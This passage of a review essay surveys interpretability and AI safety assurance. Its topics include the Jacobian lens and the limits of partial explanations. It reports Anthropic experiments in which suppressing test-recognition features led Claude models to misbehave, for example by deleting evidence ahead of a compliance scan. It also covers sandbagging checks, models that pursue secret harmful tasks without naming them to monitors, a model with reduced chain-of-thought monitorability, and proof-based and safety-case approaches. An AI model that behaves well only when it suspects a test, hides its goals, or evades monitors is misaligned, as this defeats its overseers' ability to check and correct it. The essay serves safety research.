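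Gurnee and colleagues developed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in 2026. It measures how a small change in one layer's activity affects the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averages the effect over many prompts. Suppose raising one internal value by 0.01 raises the final score for "Paris" by 0.03 on average. Each unit of that value then counts as 3 points towards "Paris". Adding up the points from all the values for each word gives a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

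The lens has helped researchers study tasks in which a model reasons in several steps or plans ahead, since a relevant word may show up inside the model before the model writes it. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the activity linked to a word and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, they have evidence that the activity affects the output, which the logit lens doesn't provide.

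Barez and colleagues point out several limits of the lens. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the words it produced were most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Earlier layers gave mostly noise, and later ones mainly showed the word the model was about to write. The lens also reads only one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. "Photoperiodism", the response of plants to the length of the day, takes several tokens. If the lens shows only "photo", a researcher can't tell whether the model is processing something about plants or about cameras.

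Another approach is to train one language model to answer questions about the internal activity of another, called the target. In a method called LatentQA, researchers give the target an instruction, such as to write with a brief sense of "triumphant hubris", and record its activity. They then train a second model, often a copy of the target, to answer questions about that activity, such as what tone the target will use.

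*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a forum essay, proposes training AI assistants to explain models in this way and describes one design, the predictive concept decoder. The decoder's first part reduces the target model's activity to a short list of concepts. The second part receives only that list and must use it to predict the target's behaviour and answer people's questions about it. The essay argues that, with enough data and computing power, such an assistant should come to understand the target completely. People could then ask it whatever they needed to know and check many of the answers by experiment.

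If this worked, the assistant would have the full explanation and people would have only its answers. Those answers might still be unfaithful, because the assistant could work out what text the target had read and reply from general knowledge. According to Barez and colleagues, Li and colleagues showed in 2026 that a model could pass the standard tests for these tools without access to the target's internal activity. In another 2026 study, Karvonen and colleagues found that AI agents with tools for reading a model's activity were no better at predicting how the model would behave in a changed situation than agents with only the transcript.

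A model may have some ability to report on its own activity. When researchers insert the pattern for a concept into a model's activity, the model can sometimes detect it, even without training for the task. But in another experiment, models had to estimate a setting that controls how random their output is. They estimated their own setting no more accurately than that of other models, which suggests they were reasoning about language models in general.

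### How complete the explanations are

Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do and are hard to apply to the most advanced systems. They don't estimate the fraction. They advise researchers to state how much of a model they examined. For example, researchers who examined the highest-scoring 10 per cent of connections and found no circuit for deception should say that they found none there, instead of saying that the model has none.

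Barez and colleagues also warn that later work may revise even careful explanations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small neural networks had learned to combine mathematical operations, a task similar to finding the result of two rotations in a row. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. The following year, Wu and colleagues found that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and each had learned a task with an exact mathematical definition.

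## How far a partial explanation can be trusted

Nobody has fully explained a large language model, so anyone who relies on transparency today relies on partial explanations. A partial explanation can reveal a fault that tests missed, but it can also lead people to believe a model is safe when a part nobody examined is faulty.

### Nanda's argument

In 2025, Neel Nanda explained why he no longer thought interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception in AI systems. Many people hold that view because a deceptive system could tell people whatever they wanted to hear, while faking its internal activity would presumably be much harder. Nanda agreed that testing a model from the outside has deep flaws, but thought people were overlooking equally deep flaws in interpretability tools. Some months later, his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to explain whole networks.

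Interpretability tools miss things. They may fail to separate overlapping features, misdescribe the ones they find, or account for only a fraction of what a model does. Researchers also have no independent record of which features a language model actually uses, so they have to judge their tools by indirect measures.

It is harder still to show that a model lacks something. Finding a circuit for deception would be important, but a researcher who finds none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether someone would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before finding nothing became reassuring. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy, readable part of a model rather than in its long tail of special cases, but he isn't sure.

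He also points out that most of the best results come from tiny or outdated models. Applying the same methods to the latest models would probably take a lot of work by other AI systems, which also make mistakes. And a capable enough model might learn to organise its internal activity in ways the tools can't read.

Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor outside testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would still use both, as layers of defence with different weaknesses. Probes take little enough computation to run all the time, and when one flags a possible problem, a slower check can follow, such as having another model read the chain of thought. Interpretability can also help explain strange behaviour, because researchers can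 use other methods to test the hypotheses it produces.

He isn't very confident in any of these forecasts about future research, and he says he can't predict what would happen if thousands of AI systems worked on interpretability. He also expects the tools to be more useful for the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, which should be easier to check.

### What a clean result is worth

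Some invented numbers show how much a tool can tell people when it finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and a tool catches 70 per cent of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. Among 1,000 models, we would expect:

| | Faulty models | Sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 45 |
| Clean result | 30 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Of the 885 models with a clean result, 30 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. Of the 115 that set off the alarm, 70 are faulty, or about 61 per cent, so an alarm is a good reason to investigate. A 3.4 per cent chance of a fault might be fine for software that sorts holiday photographs, but it would be very worrying for a system that could help someone make a biological weapon.

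A second tool with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first tool's. It would then miss 9 of the remaining 30 faulty models and pass about 812 of the 855 sound ones. The chance of a fault after two clean results would be 9 in 821, or about 1.1 per cent.

To bring the chance down to 0.1 per cent, a single tool with the same false-alarm rate would have to be far better. If m is the share of faults it misses, then

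100m / (100m + 855) = 0.001

and m is about 0.0086. The tool could miss fewer than 0.9 per cent of faults, compared with the 30 per cent it misses in the example.

Researchers would also have to show that the tool was this good, which by the 3/n rule would require it to catch about 350 known faults in a row. They would probably have to plant most of those faults, and a tool that finds planted faults may still miss ones that arise by accident. Barez and colleagues describe one encouraging result with planted faults. Earlier researchers had trained models to hide deceptive behaviour that standard tests didn't reveal, and in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the models' internal activity.

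The starting assumption that one model in ten has a fault matters just as much, and it is usually a guess. If only one model in 100 has a fault, a clean result from the original tool leaves about a 0.3 per cent chance that the model is faulty. If half of them do, the chance is 24 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about a tool and its result but reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe.

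### When tools share a blind spot

The figure of 1.1 per cent depends on the tools making independent mistakes. If both always miss the same faults and raise the same false alarms, the second result adds no information, and the chance stays at 3.4 per cent.

Real tools are likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 20 of the 100 faulty models have a kind of fault that none of the tools can detect, and that each tool independently catches seven-eighths of the other 80. Each still catches 70 faults out of 100, so a test of one tool at a time would reveal no difference. The difference appears when people combine them:

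| Clean results from | Chance of a fault if mistakes are independent | Chance of a fault with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| one tool | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| two tools | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| three tools | 0.3% | 2.5% |

A third tool adds almost nothing if it has the same blind spot as the first two. Backup programs have the same weakness when they fail on the same difficult inputs.

This could easily happen in practice, because AI companies often use their own models to check their new ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum essay about the safety report for an Anthropic model, objects that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The essay argues that some of the report's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

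An interpretability tool and an ordinary test seem more likely to fail in different cases than two interpretability tools trained on the same data. But they can still share a blind spot. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, anyone studying its internal activity during that test will also be studying it while it behaves unusually well.

### What Anthropic found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

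Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its response is probably the best case so far for partial transparency. Nanda's team cited a misbehaviour rate of about 8 per cent, but that was only one of the results.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, describes a test using 100 made-up scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model was working for a company and had been secretly passing on its employer's techniques. A compliance scan was about to expose this, but planned maintenance would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios. It also remarked in more than 80 per cent of its responses that the situation looked like a test.

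The researchers then chose 14 patterns of internal activity that might be related to recognising tests. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". They found the other four by comparing the model's activity on pairs of opposite statements, for example that it was being tested and that it was having a conversation. They reran the scenarios, suppressing one pattern at a time.

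Suppressing each pattern made the model mention tests less often. With some patterns, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios. For most, the rate was zero or between 1 and 5 per cent. When the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features as a control, the model never misbehaved.

So 8 per cent was roughly the largest of 14 results, and the largest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Even if it had been the only result, 8 in 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 15 per cent. The true rate behind the original zero could also be as high as 3 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

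The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, or only one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original 100 scenarios and more than 40 per cent of those about research. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also genuinely improved.

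In the scenario about the compliance scan, the model normally refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one pattern, it deleted them without writing any reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the original refusal may have depended partly on an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. But the suppression may instead have made the model carry out every available action without thinking, or damaged its reasoning. The researchers also adjusted the strength of the suppression by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't make the model incoherent.

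Despite these doubts, an imperfect understanding of what a few patterns represented was enough to show that a perfect score had been too reassuring. Using the same patterns to show that a model is safe would be much harder.

### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, using four test-recognition patterns and new control patterns. The controls came from pairs of harmless statements, such as that a train had arrived at a station and that it had left. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, suppressing one of the four test-recognition patterns moderately increased such behaviour. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions or requests. Suppressing the other three patterns or the controls had much smaller effects.

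Anthropic gives two interpretations of this result. Its tests may have made the model look safer than it would be in real use, where it would be less suspicious. Or suspecting a test may be one of the ways the model recognises a harmful request, and it would do the same in real use. In that case, the suppression removed a working safeguard, and the original tests were accurate. The experiment shows that the pattern affects behaviour, but not which interpretation is correct. To find out, researchers would need to know how suspicious the model is when real people make harmful requests.

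For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect than before on deception and on leaving out important information, but still called it modest. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appeared to distinguish tests from real use in most cases. The model also mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did. This had only modest effects on its behaviour so far, but Anthropic said the trend deserved close attention.

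Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 analyzes the model's internal activity in a chapter on how reliable the rest of the safety assessment is. This is roughly the role Nanda proposed for interpretability, which can show that other evidence is weaker than it seems even when it can't replace that evidence.

### Rival explanations of one network

Researchers can also be wrong about the part of a model they have examined. Suppose a small network has to answer yes if exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on. It has four neurons:

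h1 = max(0, a − b)  
h2 = max(0, b − a)  
h3 = max(0, a + b)  
h4 = max(0, a + b − 1)

It averages two quantities, h1 + h2 and h3 − 2 × h4, and answers yes if the average is above 0.25.

| a | b | h1 + h2 | h3 − 2 × h4 | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

One researcher sets h3 and h4 to zero. The network still gets all four cases right, because an average of 0.5 is enough for a yes. She concludes that the network checks whether the switches are in different positions. A colleague sets h1 and h2 to zero, gets the same perfect score, and concludes that the network counts the switches that are on and checks whether the total is one. Each has found a circuit that is sufficient for every case.

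The two explanations disagree if someone replaces the switches with dimmers and sets both halfway, at 0.5. The first researcher predicts no because the settings are the same, while her colleague predicts yes because they add up to one. The network's two quantities are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and it answers yes. The first explanation is wrong here, even though it was right about every case anyone had tried before.

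Anyone can read the formulas of a four-neuron network and see that it does both calculations. Barez and colleagues write that several competing explanations of a large model may fit all the evidence, even after careful experiments. They advise treating each one as the best account so far, and cite the small mathematical networks whose explanation researchers have already revised twice. Explanations also differ partly because researchers can describe the same circuit in terms of which words its attention heads copy or in terms of the underlying matrix algebra, depending in part on what they want to know.

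Explanations still aren't arbitrary, because two that predict different behaviour can be tested against each other, as with the dimmers. Two that always predict the same behaviour may be equally good for practical purposes. But researchers can look for a case that distinguishes two explanations only after they have thought of both.

### False confidence

Barez and colleagues say the most insidious risk of interpretability may be that people come to believe a model is safe because researchers have studied some of it. Their example is a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and announces that it found no circuit for deception. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had such a circuit, and that the circuit was equally likely to be in any part of the model's computations. Even if the team would have recognised the circuit on sight, its failure to find one lowers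 that chance only to about 7 per cent.

A team may also look in the wrong places. It might study the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to harmful behaviour, find no sign that they cause deception and call the model safer. But a feature it left out because of a harmless label could still contribute to deception. If the team studied a simpler substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, it may also have missed circuits that exist only in the original.

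Some methods can also stop working without warning. Researchers might find a pattern that makes a model less abusive in tests, then discover that strengthening it doesn't reduce abuse in new slang or other languages. A monitor that tracks particular features can miss dangerous activity in the same way, and its users would see no alert, just as they would if the model were safe.

Better reporting would help readers judge how far to trust a partial explanation. Anthropic had another model read 1,000 records of Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A researcher reviewed every record it flagged, and they found no explicit cases. The researchers also looked for tasks on which the model had got worse during training, and eight of about 200 showed a clear drop. They could explain six, and thought the other two probably reflected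 harmless variation. Even so, Anthropic wrote that subtle sandbagging that the model never mentioned "could easily go undetected" by such checks. Readers learn much more about the evidence from that caveat than they would from a statement that the model doesn't sandbag.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is the easiest partial explanation to read because the model writes it in ordinary language, but it may not be faithful. Suppose adding an applicant's postcode changes a model's decision from approval to refusal, but its written reasoning mentions only income. Every sentence in that reasoning may be true, even though the reasoning omits the postcode that changed the decision.

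Written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems. Nanda thinks a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, just as most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,738 times 2,916. If so, the steps most likely to go unwritten are those that are easy for the model. This is only limited reassurance, because more tasks become easy as models improve.

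Researchers can check whether a model's reasoning contains information hidden in its wording. Anthropic trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6's base model on 11,000 examples of written mathematical reasoning, and another copy on paraphrases of the same examples. If the original wording had contained a useful code, paraphrasing should have destroyed most of it and the second copy should have done worse. The two copies did about equally well, so nearly all the useful information was probably in the plain meaning of the text.

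That test can't detect reasoning the model never writes down. In a separate exercise, Anthropic told models to complete an ordinary task along with a secret, harmful one, while a weaker model watched for suspicious behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its written reasoning 74 per cent of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 26 per cent of the time. The exercise shows that a model can pursue a goal without naming it in its written reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often models would do this without being told to pursue such a goal.

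OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors sometimes missed what it was doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety report as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning.

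OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and thinks the problem may occur mostly in tasks that need little reasoning.

Both findings can be true, since a model can behave better while becoming harder to read, but being harder to read makes the better behaviour harder to confirm. In the earlier example, if the tool caught only 40 per cent of faults instead of 70, the chance of a fault after a clean result would be 6.6 per cent instead of 3.4. People should expect fewer warnings from less sensitive monitors even if the model hasn't improved. OpenAI's other tests give separate reasons to think that GPT-6 Astra has improved, but a fall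 in warnings from monitors that read the chain of thought is weaker evidence of improvement than it used to be.

The design of future models may make this worse. GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, letting them do more of their computation before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were worried less about GPT-6 Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people couldn't read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on a common standard for readable reasoning.

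OpenAI says it still wants to keep chains of thought useful for monitoring, but that its results show a need for auditing methods that don't depend on them. Tools that read a model's internal activity are one candidate, but researchers would have to use them without yet knowing how many faults they miss.

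## Whether understanding a model makes guarantees possible

The case for seeking transparency first depends heavily on the premise that people can't prove much about a system until they understand it. The distance network supports a weaker claim, that understanding a system makes some proofs easier. For inputs between 0 and 1, considering h1 and h2 separately gave a limit of 2 on the network's output, although the true limit is 1. Anyone who knows that h1 and h2 are never active together can see the true limit without working through cases.

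Suppose a larger network adds up the distances for 50 separate pairs. Its 100 neurons have far too many on/off patterns to check one by one, but a person who understands the network can repeat one short argument 50 times and conclude that the output never exceeds 50. Understanding makes this proof easy but isn't essential, because a verification tool that uses straight-line bounds would find the same limit without anyone knowing what the network does. A better test would use a trained network and a property that takes a lot of computation to settle by calculation alone.

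### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network had a single attention head, no layers of neurons and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences right.

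They examined one copy closely and found that it uses a simple method. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it gives weight to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 45 gets nearly 500 times as much as 40. Measurements of the other copies suggested that they all work this way.

The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each one takes a network's weights and calculates a level of accuracy that the network is certain to reach. They judged the length of a proof by how much arithmetic it requires. The table gives rough figures for five of them, averaged over the 151 networks:

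| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but bound some linked parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use the whole explanation with cruder approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

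Trying every sequence requires no understanding. There are about 16.8 million sequences, and a computer runs the network on all of them.

The second strategy works because an attention head takes a weighted average. In the sequence 5, 12, 40, 20, a mixture of 5 and 12 can't push the head's output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network answers correctly on the simpler sequences, such as 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20, it must also answer correctly on the original.

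The third strategy also uses the finding that the head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest. The proof handles all of those numbers at once by assuming the worst case.

The fourth strategy shows how much one piece of knowledge can improve a proof. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a total, another contributes −y, and y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but considering each part separately proves only that it is at least −10. The same mistake gave a limit of 2 for the distance network. Someone who knows that both parts depend on y can combine them before calculating the limit. A similar step raised the proven accuracy from about 35 to 70 per cent.

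Proofs that used more understanding of the model were generally shorter, as the premise implies. Among proofs of the same length, those based on more faithful explanations tended to give better bounds. But the proof that used no understanding gave the best guarantee, although it was millions of times longer than the proofs that used it.

Short proofs matter because testing every sequence soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 sequences, or 69 billion times as many. The work for the second strategy would grow only about sixfold. But a guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy still allows nearly one error in 20, which is far too many for a system that must fail less than once in a million uses.

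Compact proofs can also be used to grade explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. An explanation that misses much of what a model does will give a poor bound, a long proof or both, even if it sounds convincing.

### Why small errors add up

When researchers test a circuit, they often set the rest of the model to its average value. But to prove a guarantee, they have to assume that everything unexplained takes its worst possible value. If 100 unexplained parts each shift the output by 0.1 in a random direction, the total shift will typically be about 1, but the guarantee has to allow for a shift of 10.

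Gross and colleagues ran into a severe form of this problem. In their networks, the calculation that decides how much weight each number gets multiplies several tables of values together. One pattern in the product was about 620 times as strong as the next, so a description that kept only this pattern was very nearly right. To shorten the proof further, they simplified each table separately, but then they had to assume the small leftover errors combined in the worst way. The limit they could prove on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

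They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, people could understand everything important about a network and still be unable to write a short proof about it.

Later work has used compact proofs on other small networks. Wu and colleagues, who revised the explanation of networks that combine mathematical operations, also showed that a more detailed explanation gave a better bound from a proof of the same length. But researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. The proof carries a limit on the error from each layer to the next:

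error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a small difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01, the limit on the total error after 20 layers is more than 10,000.

Some of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. Suppose feature A adds 3 to a neuron's total and feature B subtracts 3. A alone makes the neuron return 3, and B alone makes it return 0. When both are active, they cancel out and the neuron returns 0, but adding their separate effects gives 3.

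The main experiments used a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, about 4,000 times as large as the networks that find the largest number. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of neurons, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee any level of performance. The researchers reduced interactions by penalising them while training the crosscoder. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer then preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

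### Using proofs to check explanations

Proofs can also come first and help people understand a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verification tools to find circuits that provably match a network over a range of inputs. The network and a proposed circuit receive the same input, and the tool tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any input in that range.

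For the distance network, h1 alone gives the right answer when the inputs are 7 and 3. If each input can move by up to 1, x1 is still larger by at least 2, so h1 alone is always right. If each can move by up to 3, the inputs might be 4 and 6, for which h1 returns 0 and the network returns 2. In experiments on image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen by testing them on sample inputs could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to an image. Their method certified that circuits would keep matching the network under such changes.

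*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verification to the features that researchers find in language models. One of its examples is a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a small rewording, the most active features were about workplace culture instead, so a safety check that relied on them would have let the request through.

Researchers measured how many of the 20 most active features survived a change of wording. For a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only about 11 of the 20 could survive when one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 5 when the sentence was rephrased. Features were more stable in some newer models, such as Google's Gemma 2, where 17 or 18 survived the change of a single word.

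Ladner and Althoff then calculated proven limits on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction could be from GPT-2's real activity under such changes. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the limit by about 90 per cent at one layer. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 features that the feature would stay active. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the one-word changes. They also had to treat each layer separately, because verification tools can't yet handle the full model.

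Researchers can prove some properties of a network without understanding how it works. They used verification tools to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks by calculation alone. Those networks have 13,000 weights, more than the networks that find the largest of four numbers. The comparison is rough because the properties differ, but understanding hasn't yet let researchers prove things about networks much larger than calculation can handle. Understanding may still become necessary as networks grow, because the work required for exhaustive testing and case-splitting can grow exponentially. Researchers have neither a full explanation of large language models nor a proof of any broad safety property for them, so nobody has tested whether understanding makes guarantees possible for the systems that worry people most.

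### Estimates that people can revise

One way to avoid the build-up of worst-case errors is to estimate an error's probable effect instead. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is working on it. ARC has described its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

Some researchers use heuristic arguments, which give an estimate based on stated but unproven assumptions. A common assumption is that two things are independent unless someone has found a reason to think they aren't. New information can change a heuristic estimate, though it doesn't overturn a valid proof.

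The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. A program classifies an AI system's output as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Estimating that chance by running the system on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the chance of each condition separately takes only about three million in total.

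But suppose someone later discovers that a single trigger makes all three conditions true at once. The estimate then rises a trillionfold, to one in a million. A proof would have had to rule out such a trigger from the start. ARC's researchers accept that their assumptions can fail, but they think that when one does, there will be a structural reason that somebody can find and add to the argument.

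ARC's method doesn't assume that a network behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. Suppose a network returns 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries, but the argument so far gives no reason to expect this. The method counts those 100 results and leaves its estimate for every other input unchanged. It doesn't extrapolate, even though that seems wasteful, because training pushes a model to do well on the examples people check, and a deceptive model might do well only on those.

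ARC's main conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that for every type of network there is a method of this kind that, given a suitable explanation of the network, estimates its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation would be used by an algorithm, so it could be about as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read. If ARC succeeds, assurance will depend on a kind of understanding, but no person will need to understand the network.

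The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also estimated some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to measure, with an error of less than 30 per cent. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method relies on the weights being random. Training adds structure that the method doesn't track, and ARC expects that structure to be much harder to handle.

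ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, gives an idea of how much harder. The simplest example has 10 weights and reads two numbers, a and b, one after the other. It has to say which is the second largest, which here means the smaller one. The researchers worked out how it does this and built a perfect version by hand. After reading both numbers, the two neurons in that version hold

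max(0, b − a) and max(0, a − b)

These are the same neurons as in the distance network, but the output subtracts one from the other instead of adding them, so its sign shows which number is smaller. In the trained version, two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000, so it sometimes makes a mistake when a and b are almost equal. The researchers used the weights alone to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the rate they measured.

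The researchers think they more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 that finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, including one that keeps track of the largest number so far. Most of the others have too many connections to separate in this way, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons become more complicated. The researchers used what they had learned to build a different network that is right 99 per cent of the time, but they couldn't use that knowledge to estimate the original network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. They say that matching sampling's efficiency would be a major breakthrough.

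ARC's long-term plan is to watch a model during training, record structure as it forms, and use the record to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. Waiting until training is over might be too late. Most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and if a model's weights hid its workings in this way, no one could discover those workings by studying the finished model.

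*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, says the group has no precise definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. He writes that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". Even if the plan works, it will produce estimates that are accurate only on average, which is weaker than a bound that holds for a particular model.

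### Ignoring detail safely

Another proposal, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), uses renormalisation, an idea from physics, to try to show that most unexplained detail can't matter. Physicists can describe a magnet without tracking every atom. They average over small groups of atoms, adjust the description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements, and repeat. They can ignore details whose effect shrinks with each step, but must keep those whose effect grows.

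If researchers could sort a network's features in this way, they might stop errors from building up. In the earlier formula, an error limit that doubled at every layer passed 10,000 after 20 layers. If each layer instead halved the error it received and added 0.01, the limit would never exceed 0.02, however many layers there were. A proof could then leave out the details without explaining them.

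The hard part is finding the right scale. Physicists can use distance for magnets, but in a language model, "large scale" might refer to the topic of a long passage, the strongest patterns of internal activity, or something nobody has identified yet. Interpretability tools also impose their own scales. A small sparse autoencoder might find one feature for scientists, while a larger one finds separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want to know when such divisions match the ones the model uses.

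Their paper is a research plan and doesn't prove a bound for any language model. They hope for guarantees "or at least diagnostics" that show when people can ignore fine detail. They don't claim that neural networks behave exactly like the systems physicists study. Attackers may be a particular problem for this approach. A detail that has no effect on ordinary inputs could matter a great deal on an input designed to exploit it, and a worst-case guarantee would have to cover that input too.

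### Safety cases

Companies have to decide whether to release models while nobody can prove much about them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal version to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including car making and healthcare, have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies.

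A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into narrower ones. Each needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence is good enough. Suppose a company wants to use a model to write its internal software, and claims that the model won't seriously damage its systems. The company could argue that the model can't do such damage, citing tests of the model's abilities. It could argue that its security measures would stop the model, citing trials in which testers tell the model to attack them, or a proof about a firewall. Or it could argue that the model wouldn't try to cause damage.

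Understanding the model matters most for the last argument, because good behaviour in tests can't settle it. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't prove it either, but a reviewer would want evidence of that kind. The argument about security measures depends much less on this understanding, so a company could make a reasonable case for a limited use while knowing little about how the model works.

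Feakins and colleagues think most safety cases for advanced AI fall short of the standard in other industries. In many of them, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers test their designs too, but they mainly argue that an aircraft is safe because of how they designed and built it. One published outline lists evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but includes no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

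Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases harm how people think, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document people produce to approve a decision they have already made.

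They would also have developers consider, before building a model, the risks of a design that performs better but makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow. A company planning to use looped transformers, as OpenAI did in GPT-6 Astra, would then have to explain before training how it would check a model whose written reasoning might reveal less.
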